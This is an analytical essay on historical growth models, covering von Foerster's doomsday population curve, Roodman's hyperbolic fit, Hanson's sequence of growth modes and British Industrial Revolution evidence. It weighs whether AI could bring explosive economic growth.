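People have been extending accelerating curves into the future for more than a century. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal output was doubling, and later extended it to human thought. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Output that doubles at regular intervals grows only exponentially and never reaches infinity, so the coal figures alone could not have given Adams a date.

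The best-known forecast had better data behind it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years. The best fit had B close to 1, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

The exact day was a joke. *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, points out that it was Heinz von Foerster's 115th birthday. The worry behind the date was serious, though, and von Foerster proposed holding population steady by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

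UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* reported that the day passed without incident. During the 1970s and 1980s, von Foerster's curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections, and population fell below it only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Willms, however, puts population still slightly above the curve in 1994.

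Population growth had peaked a quarter of a century earlier, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, and the rate has since halved. With B at 1, the growth rate on von Foerster's curve is 1 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity, which gives 1.7 per cent for 1968 and 3 per cent for 1993. Actual growth at its peak was faster than the curve's, so population built up a lead that took decades to disappear. Anyone checking only the total number of people would have thought the forecast was still accurate long after growth had begun to slow.

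The link between income and children changed. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Kremer's explanation fits the model. Population cannot grow infinitely fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, births no longer keep up and people get richer. Richer parents can earn more in the time that children take up, and they spend more on educating each child. Past some level of income, they have fewer children and population growth slows.

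Kremer therefore expected the simple curve to fail eventually, for a reason other than famine or overcrowding. But he was writing in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible in the data, so he explained the break well but didn't predict it.

The economy stopped following its own accelerating curve at about the same time. Output kept growing, but more of the gain went into higher incomes and less into additional people. A richer family might buy a car or a washing machine, but these purchases don't add to the number of people who could invent something. World output has doubled about three times since 1960. With B at 0.55, that should have roughly tripled its growth rate, but growth has stayed around 3 or 4 per cent.

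### Could AI restart the loop?

Those who expect AI to bring explosive growth often accept this account of the slowdown. They think the loop broke when extra output stopped producing extra inventors, and that AI could restore it. If machines could do research, the economy could spend its output on more computers, run more artificial researchers on them, and use their discoveries to produce more output. A company could copy these researchers as soon as it had the hardware, whereas a child takes twenty years or more to become a researcher, and parents decide how many children to have.

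Roodman's worked example, published by Open Philanthropy, shows how fast such a loop could run. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from 2 units to 6 and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with the first generation's fourfold increase.

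The example assumes that an economy can turn output into labour, which stopped being true when richer people chose smaller families. AI that could replace workers and researchers would make it true again, unless Jones's weak links limited growth.

Standard growth theory produces steady growth only because economists assume that something outside the model, usually technology, improves at a constant rate. If every input depends on past output, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Roodman therefore argues that the steady growth of the past 150 years in the leading economies needs explaining, and that it may be a pause in the acceleration. Kremer's figures show an earlier pause, in which world population was slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200, and then grew faster than it had before the pause.

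The comparison with the Middle Ages is not very convincing. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests caused that pause, and it ended when they were over. Nobody has a similar reason to expect large families to return. The medieval pause also lasted only a small part of the time the economy then took to double, whereas the present one has already lasted about three doublings.

Sceptics see the break in the trend as the main lesson. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose recent comment in Science was reported by Tiroler Tageszeitung, thinks that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a universal law. The curve described the past well for as long as more food meant more people. Its good fit did not show that this would stop, and the curve failed within a decade of von Foerster's paper. A feedback loop that runs through machines could fail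 at a different point, for example if discoveries came to depend on slow experiments or scarce materials.

The history of the loop makes renewed acceleration more plausible than the past century alone would suggest. It gives a known mechanism and a specific reason why that mechanism stopped. But the fitted curve can't be used to predict when an AI version would begin or how fast it would run, because its constants describe people having children and ideas. Roodman's 2047 is the date at which that human process would have reached infinity if it had never broken down, so it doesn't indicate when machines will be able to do research.

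## The model in which growth jumps from one steady rate to another

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson treats the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution as the only two events that permanently changed the human economy's growth rate. Each long period between such events is a growth mode, in which output keeps doubling at roughly regular intervals however large the economy becomes. In a model with a single accelerating curve, the two events are just places where the curve gets steeper.

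Hanson wrote the paper in 1998 and revised it until December 2000, changing some of the numbers. The May 2000 version gives the data, fits and tests in full.

### Three or four steady rates

According to Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to model output instead of population over such a long span. The May 2000 series has 54 data points and starts two million years ago. Most of the points are De Long's preferred estimates, which include the extra fourfold rise for new goods. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used populations of about 10,000 around two million BC, inferred from genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

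The simpler of the two models is a sum of exponentials. It treats world output as the total of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. The fast-growing economies start very small compared with the large, slow-growing ones, so for a long time the total grows slowly. Eventually a fast-growing economy becomes the largest, and from then on the total grows at its rate.

Hanson needed four exponential terms to fit the data well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Three of the terms matched hunting, farming and industry. The other, which doubled every 58 years, matched no obvious kind of economy. Hanson thought it appeared only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

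The other model lets modes help or replace each other. Two modes with outputs x and y combine as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this form constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is large, the bigger mode gets nearly all the weight, so the economy switches quickly when one mode overtakes the other. If a is close to 0, the weights shift slowly even while y grows much faster than x.

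In the best fit, the parameter a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. It was only 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that better farming freed workers for industry, while industrial technology often improved farming. With three modes, the model's average error was 1.7 per cent.

| Mode (May 2000 version) | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from | Rise in output, CES |
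|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 590-fold so far |

The last column compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. This is how industry can already have raised output 590-fold before becoming the largest mode.

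The CES formula implies that a new mode's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 4.4 / (a · d) years, where d is the gap between the two growth rates. This is about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry. With a plain sum (a = 1), an industrial mode that doubled every 6.3 years would have made the same rise in about 40 years.

In the CES version, growth is still rising towards a pace at which world output would double every 6.3 years, because the change from farming to industry is only half complete. World output has never doubled that fast, but in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* Hanson still described the world as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, or growth of about 12 per cent a year.

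### What the small errors are worth

The gap between average errors of 2 and 10 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the models have more adjustable numbers than others. The four-term sum has eight, a size and a growth rate for each term. The CES version also has eight, while a simple hyperbola has three. Extra adjustable numbers bring a curve closer to the data even when they correspond to nothing real.

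The data are also much less accurate than the fit. If the population estimate for AD 1 may be wrong by half, a curve within 2 per cent of most estimates fits that closely partly because scholars filled in the gaps smoothly.

The hunting mode has the weakest support. Roodman traced the estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC to a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss. Weiss assumed 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people. When Roodman asked about this, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. If 9.65 million is right, there were more than twice as many people then as in 10,000 BC, and the estimates no longer show steady growth through the hunting era. The estimate for two million BC includes only the breeding population from which people today descend, so the total may have been much larger.

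Hanson tested how well the models predicted data that had not been used to fit them. Fitted only to the figures up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to De Long's estimate of 37-fold. The CES version, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold. The plain sum did well, but the test covered the continuation of an existing growth mode, so it doesn't show that the model could have predicted the start of a new one.

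The CES fit overestimates growth after 2000. It implies that growth averaged a little over 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019 and was rising. Actual growth averaged 3.7 per cent, or 4.4 per cent if we add 0.7 points for new goods, in line with De Long's adjustment. Growth has since edged down.

### How a jump arises without warning

Suppose one sector makes up 1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by share of output.

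| Year | Fast sector's share at the start of the year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 22.6% | 24.2% |

Three years before the table starts, the sector adds only about 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to distinguish from normal variation. In the table's first two years, total growth is still within the range of an ordinary good year. In year 7, it passes 30 per cent and counts as explosive. A forecaster who extrapolated from total growth would not have seen this coming until about year 3. Anyone with figures for the sector itself would have seen it double every year from the start.

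Hanson described a more extreme case, in which output in a new mode of growth doubles every 2.3 weeks and the mode combines with industry as gradually as industry did with farming. In the year before anyone notices the new mode, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its previous level. In the next year, which Hanson arbitrarily set at 2041, the growth rate rises by 6 per cent of its previous level, for example from 4 per cent to 4.24 per cent. Within six years, output has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

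Past sectors may have behaved similarly. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists was the new mode growing inside the old one. If so, a count of journals in 1800 would have shown the world economy's future growth rate a hundred years before total output did.

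But Hanson picked out the journals in hindsight. At any time many things are growing much faster than the economy, and as Hanson says, nearly all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Figures for individual sectors can therefore only show which ones might take over.

The example in the table also assumes that the price of the sector's output stays the same. If a sector makes twice as much each year but the price halves, its share of the economy stays at 1 per cent and total growth never rises. Computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades when Hanson wrote, and world growth had stayed about the same.

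### The forecast of a doubling time in weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had from one another. In the CES version, farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson took a third ratio from animal evolution, in which the largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hunters' output doubled roughly 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next mode. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year.

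Hanson called this estimate remarkably precise, but the precision depends on the choice of model. The same arithmetic with the plain sum gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, yet the longest doubling time from the plain sum is about 160 times the shortest from the CES version.

The forecast also changed over time. Hanson (1998) announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* with a much wider range. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. He later restated the forecast in *Testing My Growth Model* as a prediction to be tested against future events.

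| Version | Next doubling time | When the new mode arrives |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 announcement | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| May 2000, plain sum | About 18 days to four years | 1963, 2032 or 2066 |
| May 2000, CES | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1976 or 1996 |
| December 2000 abstract | Days, not years | Within the next century |
| *Testing My Growth Model* | A month or less | Within a century or so |

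With so few past cases, the predicted date depends on what is counted. In the May 2000 version, Hanson asked when industry would have raised output by as many doublings as each earlier mode did. Three of the dates were already in the past when Hanson published them, including both of those listed for the CES version. Comparing industry with the growth of animal brains, which went through about 16 doublings, moves the date to 2072. Counting the doublings of the mode itself, instead of those of total output, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

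The same method would have worked badly in 1700. A forecaster who knew the farming mode perfectly would still have had only one earlier transition between human economies to learn from. Assuming that the next mode would speed up growth as much as farming had, they would have predicted that output would double every 3.7 years. They would also have expected farming to last until around AD 3200, if it went through as many doublings as hunting had. In fact, a faster mode overtook farming in 1730, by the plain sum's dating, and output today takes about 20 years to double.

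Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. This could explain why a jump comes late, but not why it should multiply the growth rate by about as much as the last one did. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, makes the same objection in *A note on historical economic growth*, though he still finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

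Hanson answers people who find it absurd that an economy could double every two weeks by arguing that an accurate forecast made before the earlier jumps would have sounded just as absurd. That is a fair response to disbelief, but it doesn't add to what we can learn from two or three past cases.

### Which model fits better?

Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman debated the two models in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Garfinkel leaned towards some kind of jump around the Industrial Revolution, but he didn't defend Hanson's steady exponential growth within each era. He thought it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular and stayed below a rough upper limit until something removed that limit. Christiano defended continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation, as in Roodman's model.

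Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed about what was plausible before they looked at the figures. Christiano thought that growth that rises steadily but noisily is at least as simple an idea as growth that jumps twice. He suspected that people took the jumps seriously only because of a traditional story about revolutions, which rests on much the same guesswork as the old population figures. Garfinkel gave more weight to historians' accounts and to differences in how the eras worked. For example, nomadic foragers could not build up draft animals and other capital as farmers could.

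Christiano accepted that farming could cause a real jump. If people both forage and farm, and only farm output is growing quickly, growth in total food speeds up once farming supplies a large share. He saw no comparably simple explanation for a jump caused by industry. Garfinkel had listed seven ways industrial economies differ from earlier ones, including energy sources, education and financial institutions. Christiano replied that if seven separate things drive growth, and each changes at its own time, overall growth should change smoothly. Garfinkel answered that the seven had changed within the same few centuries, probably because some caused others, though he admitted that something about this remained mysterious.

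The number of adjustable parameters also counts against the model with jumps. Roodman's model has four, while each of Hanson's has eight. Christiano argued that extra parameters make a good fit easier to get, and that they also make any particular version of a model less likely at the outset than any particular version of a simpler one. Even someone who thinks three modes as likely as one curve must divide that belief among all the possible dates, sizes and speeds of the modes.

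Christiano's best evidence was the period after 1500, for which the figures are least bad. He said three exponentials fit that period terribly. Hanson's own results support Christiano, since the plain sum needed an extra 58-year mode to fit these centuries, and the CES version needed a transition of more than 400 years, which is hard to tell from a gradual acceleration.

Garfinkel replied that a real change of regime need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially in a world total, because new methods reach different countries at different times. American crops such as maize and potatoes also raised the Old World's population after 1500, which he saw as something of a fluke. The population figures are also uncertain; he recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. These are good reasons not to reject every kind of jump,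 but they also make the idea harder to test, because a jump that can have any shape is compatible with almost any data.

Roodman thought that most of this debate lacked a clear standard for a good fit. Anyone can draw a curve through data, even through the outline of the Manhattan skyline, and call the remaining gaps random error. The test is whether the errors look random. Long runs of errors in the same direction mean that the errors are correlated and that the model has probably left something out. Kremer had checked for this, but Hanson and Garfinkel had not.

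Roodman's own model failed the check because its predictions are too low for the nineteenth century and too high since 1960. It passed a separate test of whether its errors were spread as widely as they should be, but only with one observation per decade after 1950, which may be too few to reveal a problem. Christiano agreed that one slow doubling makes another more likely. The model leaves this out, so its forecasts are too confident. He added that Hanson's version also fails to explain the recent slowdown, since it implies that growth should still be rising.

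Prehistory is a bigger problem for the smooth model. When Roodman fitted it to figures going back to one million BC, it gave humanity a 97.8 per cent chance of never taking off. Only one of the 99 histories he simulated from that date took off. With a start in 10,000 BC, that chance falls to almost zero. Roodman prefers the later start partly because language may have changed how technology develops, perhaps 50,000 years ago. That choice is reasonable, but it means the smooth model works best when the data leave out one possible jump.

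Roodman ended up open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but he complained that nobody had a simple theory of how an economy's present state leads to the next episode. Taken literally, Hanson's sum requires every mode to have existed from the beginning. An industrial sector that doubles every 15 years grows a billionfold in 450 years, so in about 1450 it would have supported only a few people, and in Roman times far less than one person. Garfinkel pointed to formal models in which industry becomes worthwhile only once technology reaches a certain level. They show that a jump is possible in theory, though he did not fully believe any of them.

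The data can't settle the dispute. Data from before 1500 are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating, and data from after 1500 show a long transition that neither simple model describes well.

### What each model implies about another acceleration

The step model and the hyperbolic model are more alike than they look. In Hanson's CES table, output rises about 480-fold under hunting before growth becomes 246 times as fast, and about 190-fold under farming before growth becomes 144 times as fast. Across these steps, the growth rate therefore rises with roughly the 0.9th power of output, as it would on a hyperbola.

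Roodman noticed that infinitely many such jumps could happen in a finite time. Suppose a mode with a two-week doubling time lasts for eight doublings, and each later mode also lasts for eight doublings but is 150 times as fast as the one before. The first lasts 16 weeks, the next about 18 hours and the one after that about seven minutes, and the whole infinite series takes less than 17 weeks. Hanson did not expect an endless series, and thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

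The models do differ in the growth they predict before a sudden change. On the accelerating curve, the growth rate should rise with each doubling of output, so decades of steady growth are evidence that the process has stopped or changed. In a sequence of modes, growth is normally steady until shortly before the next mode begins. AI Impacts similarly notes that growth would be slower than on the accelerating curve if the current mode continued, but that a new and much faster mode might begin at some point.

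Garfinkel thought that someone fully convinced that growth has jumped twice should ask how likely a third jump is. He put the probability above 50 per cent, depending on one's starting assumptions, but lower than the accelerating curve would give. His estimate doesn't cover when a third jump would happen. Roodman, by contrast, gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

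Christiano's rule of thumb was that each doubling of output brings a significant chance of acceleration, whichever model is right. He accepted that decades of stagnation should lower that chance. His overall answer on whether growth would soon take off was "maybe, maybe not", but he considered even that an important departure from assuming the future will be like the recent past.

Karnofsky had used the accelerating curve in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would follow if past growth was instead a series of modes. He thinks his conclusions would still look about right, but the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. His case that AI could cause explosive growth comes mainly from economic theory, in which automating both research and production speeds up growth, and the historical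 curve only adds some support. He also uses history to answer the objection that explosive growth would break a long record of steady growth. He thinks one or two jumps in the record are enough to answer it, though a smooth acceleration would answer it a little better.

Karnofsky is right that another acceleration is possible, because both readings of the past include at least one large rise in the growth rate. The forecasts of when it would happen are much less secure. Roodman's median date is 2047, and the dates in Hanson's May 2000 paper run from 1963 to 2162.

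## How sudden the Industrial Revolution was

A sharp break in one country's growth may not show up in world totals. British figures are the best place to look for one, because Britain industrialised first and English records of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century.

### How the take-off got slower

Older accounts described the Industrial Revolution as a take-off, with almost no growth for centuries and then a sharp rise around 1800 as cotton mills and ironworks spread. Their figures came largely from Walther Hoffmann, who estimated industrial output, and from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. Hoffmann had no data for many industries, so he assumed they grew at the average rate of those he could measure, which included the fast-growing cotton and iron industries. Cotton and iron each made up about 6 per cent of industry, but his assumption in effect doubled the weight of each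 to 12 per cent, so he overestimated total industrial growth. Deane and Cole attributed export booms to new techniques, when the booms owed more to wars and to the growing population of the colonies.

Knick Harley published much lower figures in 1982, and Nicholas Crafts made similar revisions in 1983 and 1985. On Harley's figures, industrial output grew by 1.5 to 1.7 per cent a year between 1770 and 1815, and by 2.9 to 3.3 per cent between 1815 and 1841. Most of the economy grew more slowly than industry. National income per person grew by only about 0.33 per cent a year in the first period and 0.86 per cent in the second.

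If income grew more slowly after 1770 than once thought, it must have started higher to reach its nineteenth-century level, so some of the growth must have happened earlier. Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, describes a growing though not universal consensus that growth was slower. This led some scholars to want to drop the term "Industrial Revolution", because it suggests a change as sudden as the French Revolution.

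Broadberry and colleagues then extended the estimates back to 1270. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry estimates that income per person grew by 0.13 per cent a year from 1086 to 1700. He does not consider even the higher rate of 1700–1870 particularly fast. Broadberry and Zhai (2025) argue in *Innovation and the Great Divergence* that growth in north-west Europe after 1700 continued a process that had begun in the fourteenth century.

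The early growth came in episodes. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, identifies two in Britain, in the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, both while the population was falling. Between them, income held steady instead of falling back. Using annual figures for six countries, Fouquet and Broadberry (2015), in *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*, agree that sustained growth is recent but reject the idea that living standards showed no long-run growth before industrialization. Critics read similar data as a record of temporary growth. In Holland, for example, income per person peaked in the 1590s and then made no meaningful gains for almost two centuries.

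Broadberry thinks the most important factor in Britain's rise was that its economy seldom shrank. Suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent in good years and shrinks by 2 per cent in bad ones. If half the years are bad, it doesn't grow in the long run. If only a quarter are bad, it grows by about 1 per cent a year on average. Long-run growth can therefore rise without faster growth in the good years.

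Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* argues that the change was abrupt. In successful economies, efficiency growth rose from close to zero to close to 1 per cent a year, and in England this seems to have happened within 50 years of 1800. Clark's measure of efficiency differs from what Broadberry measures. Both of Broadberry's early episodes of growth came while the population was falling, so they may owe more to extra land per person than to better techniques.

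### Reading productivity from wages

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separated the effect of population from that of productivity in England between 1250 and 1870. They began with a simple equation for the wage that employers will pay when the amount of land is fixed:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

W is the real daily wage, A is productivity (TFP), Z is land and L is the number of workers. The number α measures how strongly crowding pushes wages down. In logarithms, written in lower case, the equation becomes

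w = φ + a − α · l

where φ is a constant. This is a labour-demand curve. If only the population changes, the economy slides along the curve, with more workers earning less each. If productivity improves, the whole curve shifts upwards, and the same number of workers earn more. Anyone who knows wages, population and α can therefore calculate productivity as whatever is left over.

For wages, Bouscasse and colleagues used the pay of unskilled building workers. For population before 1540, they used records from individual villages and manors. Clark had already combined these records into a national series, but he made assumptions about productivity to do so. If they had used his series, their results would have partly reflected those assumptions.

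Estimating α is difficult because wages and population affect each other, and better technology can raise both. The Black Death of 1348 helps because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages or technology. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers, a law of 1351, was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague. They estimated an α of 0.70, which means that halving the number of workers raises wages by about 62 per cent if technology stays the same.

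Plagues roughly halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown over that period, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above what the earlier relationship between wages and population would predict.

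Bouscasse and colleagues also estimated models that add machines and buildings and allow the importance of land to change after 1760. The table shows productivity growth per decade in each version.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital and a falling role for land (preferred) | 0% | 2% | 5% |

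The evidence for the two dates at which growth changes is different. The first date, 1600, was estimated from the data. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 59 per cent, but the fuller versions strongly favour 1600. In separate research, Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi also found that the share of workers in farming began a long decline at about that time.

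Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the second date, 1810, in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution, and their model gives each period a single average growth rate. The model can show that productivity grew faster after 1810 than before, but it could hardly distinguish a gradual rise in growth over fifty years from a sudden jump.

The productivity figures include anything that raised the demand for labour but isn't modelled separately, such as foreign trade, better institutions and colonial exploitation. They are also based on the assumption that wages reflected what workers produced, though the growth rates would not be distorted if employers underpaid workers by a constant proportion. The number of days people worked matters more. If it changed as much as Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate, productivity grew by 3 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 6 per cent a decade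 afterwards.

An increase in days worked per year may also explain part of the conflict between Broadberry's figures and the evidence on daily wages. Daily wages fell between 1450 and 1600 as the population recovered, yet his figures show income per person staying roughly level. Humphries and Weisdorf find that people worked far fewer days after the Black Death, but were working as many as before it by the early seventeenth century. Families could have kept up their yearly income by working more days at lower pay.

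In Clark's favour, productivity growth before 1800 was tiny by modern standards, at 2 per cent a decade, or 0.2 per cent a year. The larger disagreement is over growth after 1810, which was about 0.5 per cent a year in the preferred version, half of what Clark reports. The versions that ignore land's falling role give 1.6 to 1.9 per cent.

### Coal and the land limit

Before coal, nearly everything the economy used came from land. Fields fed the people and draught animals that did most of the mechanical work, woods supplied the heat for smelting, and cloth and leather came from plants and animals. Business Insider's *An Amazing Chart On Energy Use During The Industrial Revolution* sets out the historian Tony Wrigley's argument that this dependence on land made lasting growth impossible. Plants capture less than half a per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, and people could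 produce more only by farming worse land or working existing land harder, both of which eventually brought falling returns. Coal eased this limit on growth because a mine yields a great deal of energy from very little land.

Bouscasse and colleagues used rents to measure the change. Rents rose only modestly after 1760, even though the population and the stock of machines and buildings grew quickly while the amount of land stayed the same. If the economy had still needed land as much as before, landowners could have charged far more.

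In the model with capital, the ratio of total rents to total wages is α / (1 − α − β), where β is the equivalent for capital of α for land. The effect of crowding on wages now depends on α / (1 − β), which keeps its Black Death value of 0.70. α is 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution and has to fall to 0.29 by 1860 to match the rents.

The jump in productivity around 1810 looks much larger in a model that ignores the fall in α. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 45 per cent to offset the crowding when α is 0.54 (2^0.54 is about 1.45), but by only 22 per cent when α is 0.29. England's population grew very fast after 1760, and wages eventually rose too. If α stays at its old value, productivity must have grown by 16 per cent a decade to account for both.

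Growth was just as fast even if the rest of the acceleration is called "structural change". Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether it counts as productivity depends on how detailed the model is. Any assessment of whether inventions transformed the economy should therefore include its falling dependence on land, which steam engines helped make possible.

*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay about AI, argues that the escape from land would have been enough by itself to cause the take-off. This goes further than Bouscasse and colleagues, who attribute much of the faster output growth to that escape but find, in their preferred version, that productivity growth also more than doubled. British growth was also far below 30 per cent a year, a rate used to define explosive growth.

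The essay stresses that the take-off, the falling importance of land and the spread of steam power came at about the same time. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, suggest a longer process. The growth rates below are calculated from those estimates.

| Period | Growth in coal use per year | Growth in all energy use per year | Coal's share of energy at the end |
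|---|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 1700–1750 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1750–1800 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 79% |
| 1800–1850 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 92% |

Coal supplied about a tenth of all energy in 1560 and half in 1700, more than a century before steam added much to British growth. Coal use grew by between 1 and 3 per cent a year throughout, so no single period stands out as its takeoff. Total energy use accelerated more sharply, partly because coal use was growing faster and partly because coal had become most of the total. Hanson's growth modes combine in a similar way, with total growth speeding up as the faster-growing mode becomes most of the total.

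By 1850, the country used almost eleven times as much energy as in 1700. Sources other than coal supplied 146 of the 1,835 petajoules it consumed, less than a tenth. Without coal or something like it, the country would not have had enough land to sustain growth on that scale.

### Fifteen times faster, or one percentage point

People who think AI could raise growth tenfold often cite Britain as a precedent. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) puts growth in British income per person at 0.07 per cent a year between 1252 and 1652 and 1.02 per cent between 1850 and 1913, a roughly fifteenfold rise. Multiplying today's growth rate of 2 per cent by the same factor gives about 29 per cent, close to the threshold for explosive growth.

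That multiple is very sensitive to the earlier growth rate, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small differences. Growth rose about eightfold using Broadberry's estimate of 0.13 per cent for 1086–1700, but about fivefold using the 0.20 per cent that Broadberry and colleagues give for 1270–1700.

Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* gives a rougher outline of the past, in which growth rises from 0.01 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent around 1750, 1 per cent around 1870, and then 2 per cent. On these figures, the last step only doubled the growth rate but added more percentage points than either of the earlier tenfold steps.

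Clancy's own objection is that, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, years in which income grew ten times as fast as the long-run average were fairly common. That average was 0.07 per cent, and a good harvest could easily bring growth of 0.7 per cent. Ten times today's rate is 20 per cent, and years like that are now much rarer. An eighteenth-century forecast of 1 per cent growth would therefore have described something that had often happened, at least for a year.

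To allow for this, Clancy measures the British acceleration in standard deviations, which show how far annual growth typically is from its average. An acceleration of the same number of standard deviations today would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8 per cent a year, a real improvement but far short of a tenfold rise. Adding the British increase of 0.95 percentage points to today's 2 per cent gives nearly the same answer.

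Annual variation is an odd standard for judging the size of a lasting change, though. A failed harvest lowers income one year, and a normal harvest restores it the next. Growth is terrible one year and excellent the next, but income hasn't changed in the long run. If better granaries had made England's growth steadier, the Industrial Revolution would count as a bigger jump by Clancy's method, even with the same mines and factories.

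Averaging over longer periods removes most of the effect of harvests, and Clancy's point still partly holds. The estimates Bouscasse and colleagues use show real incomes in England rising by 70 per cent between 1270 and 1440, after allowing for changes in days worked. That is about 0.31 per cent a year for 170 years, more than four times the average in Clancy's early period. But the population was falling for much of that time, and wages later fell back. A measure based only on speed leaves out that nineteenth-century incomes rose while the population was growing quickly, and that the gains lasted.

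Clancy's figures also leave out population growth. Harley estimates that Britain's total income grew by 2.23 per cent a year between 1815 and 1841, more than twice as fast as income per person. Arguments based on gross world product use total output, so they start from a larger acceleration than Clancy's.

People who expect explosive growth can reply that their argument doesn't require another jump as large as Britain's. They think Britain shows that growth can change permanently when an economy escapes its tightest limit, which was land then and may be labour now. How much growth changes depends, on this view, on the limit and on what replaces it. This is a better use of the precedent than multiplying by fifteen, but it doesn't provide a growth rate. Clancy is right that the Industrial Revolution does not make growth of 20 or 30 per cent familiar.

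### Large, fast or unforeseen

The change was certainly large, and the model shows how moderate shifts could make it so. Even in a Malthusian economy, steady productivity growth can hold wages above their stagnant level, up to a ceiling where population growth cancels any further gain. Bouscasse and colleagues show that, in logarithms, the height of this ceiling above the stagnant wage is

μ / (α · γ)

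Here μ is productivity growth and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. Before 1800, μ was 2 per cent a decade and α was 0.54. By 1860, μ had risen to 5 per cent and α had fallen to 0.29. If γ stayed the same, the expression became almost five times as large. The expression is the logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to the stagnant wage, so a ceiling that had been twice that wage would have risen to about 25 times it. Incomes could then keep growing for a very long time before population caught up.

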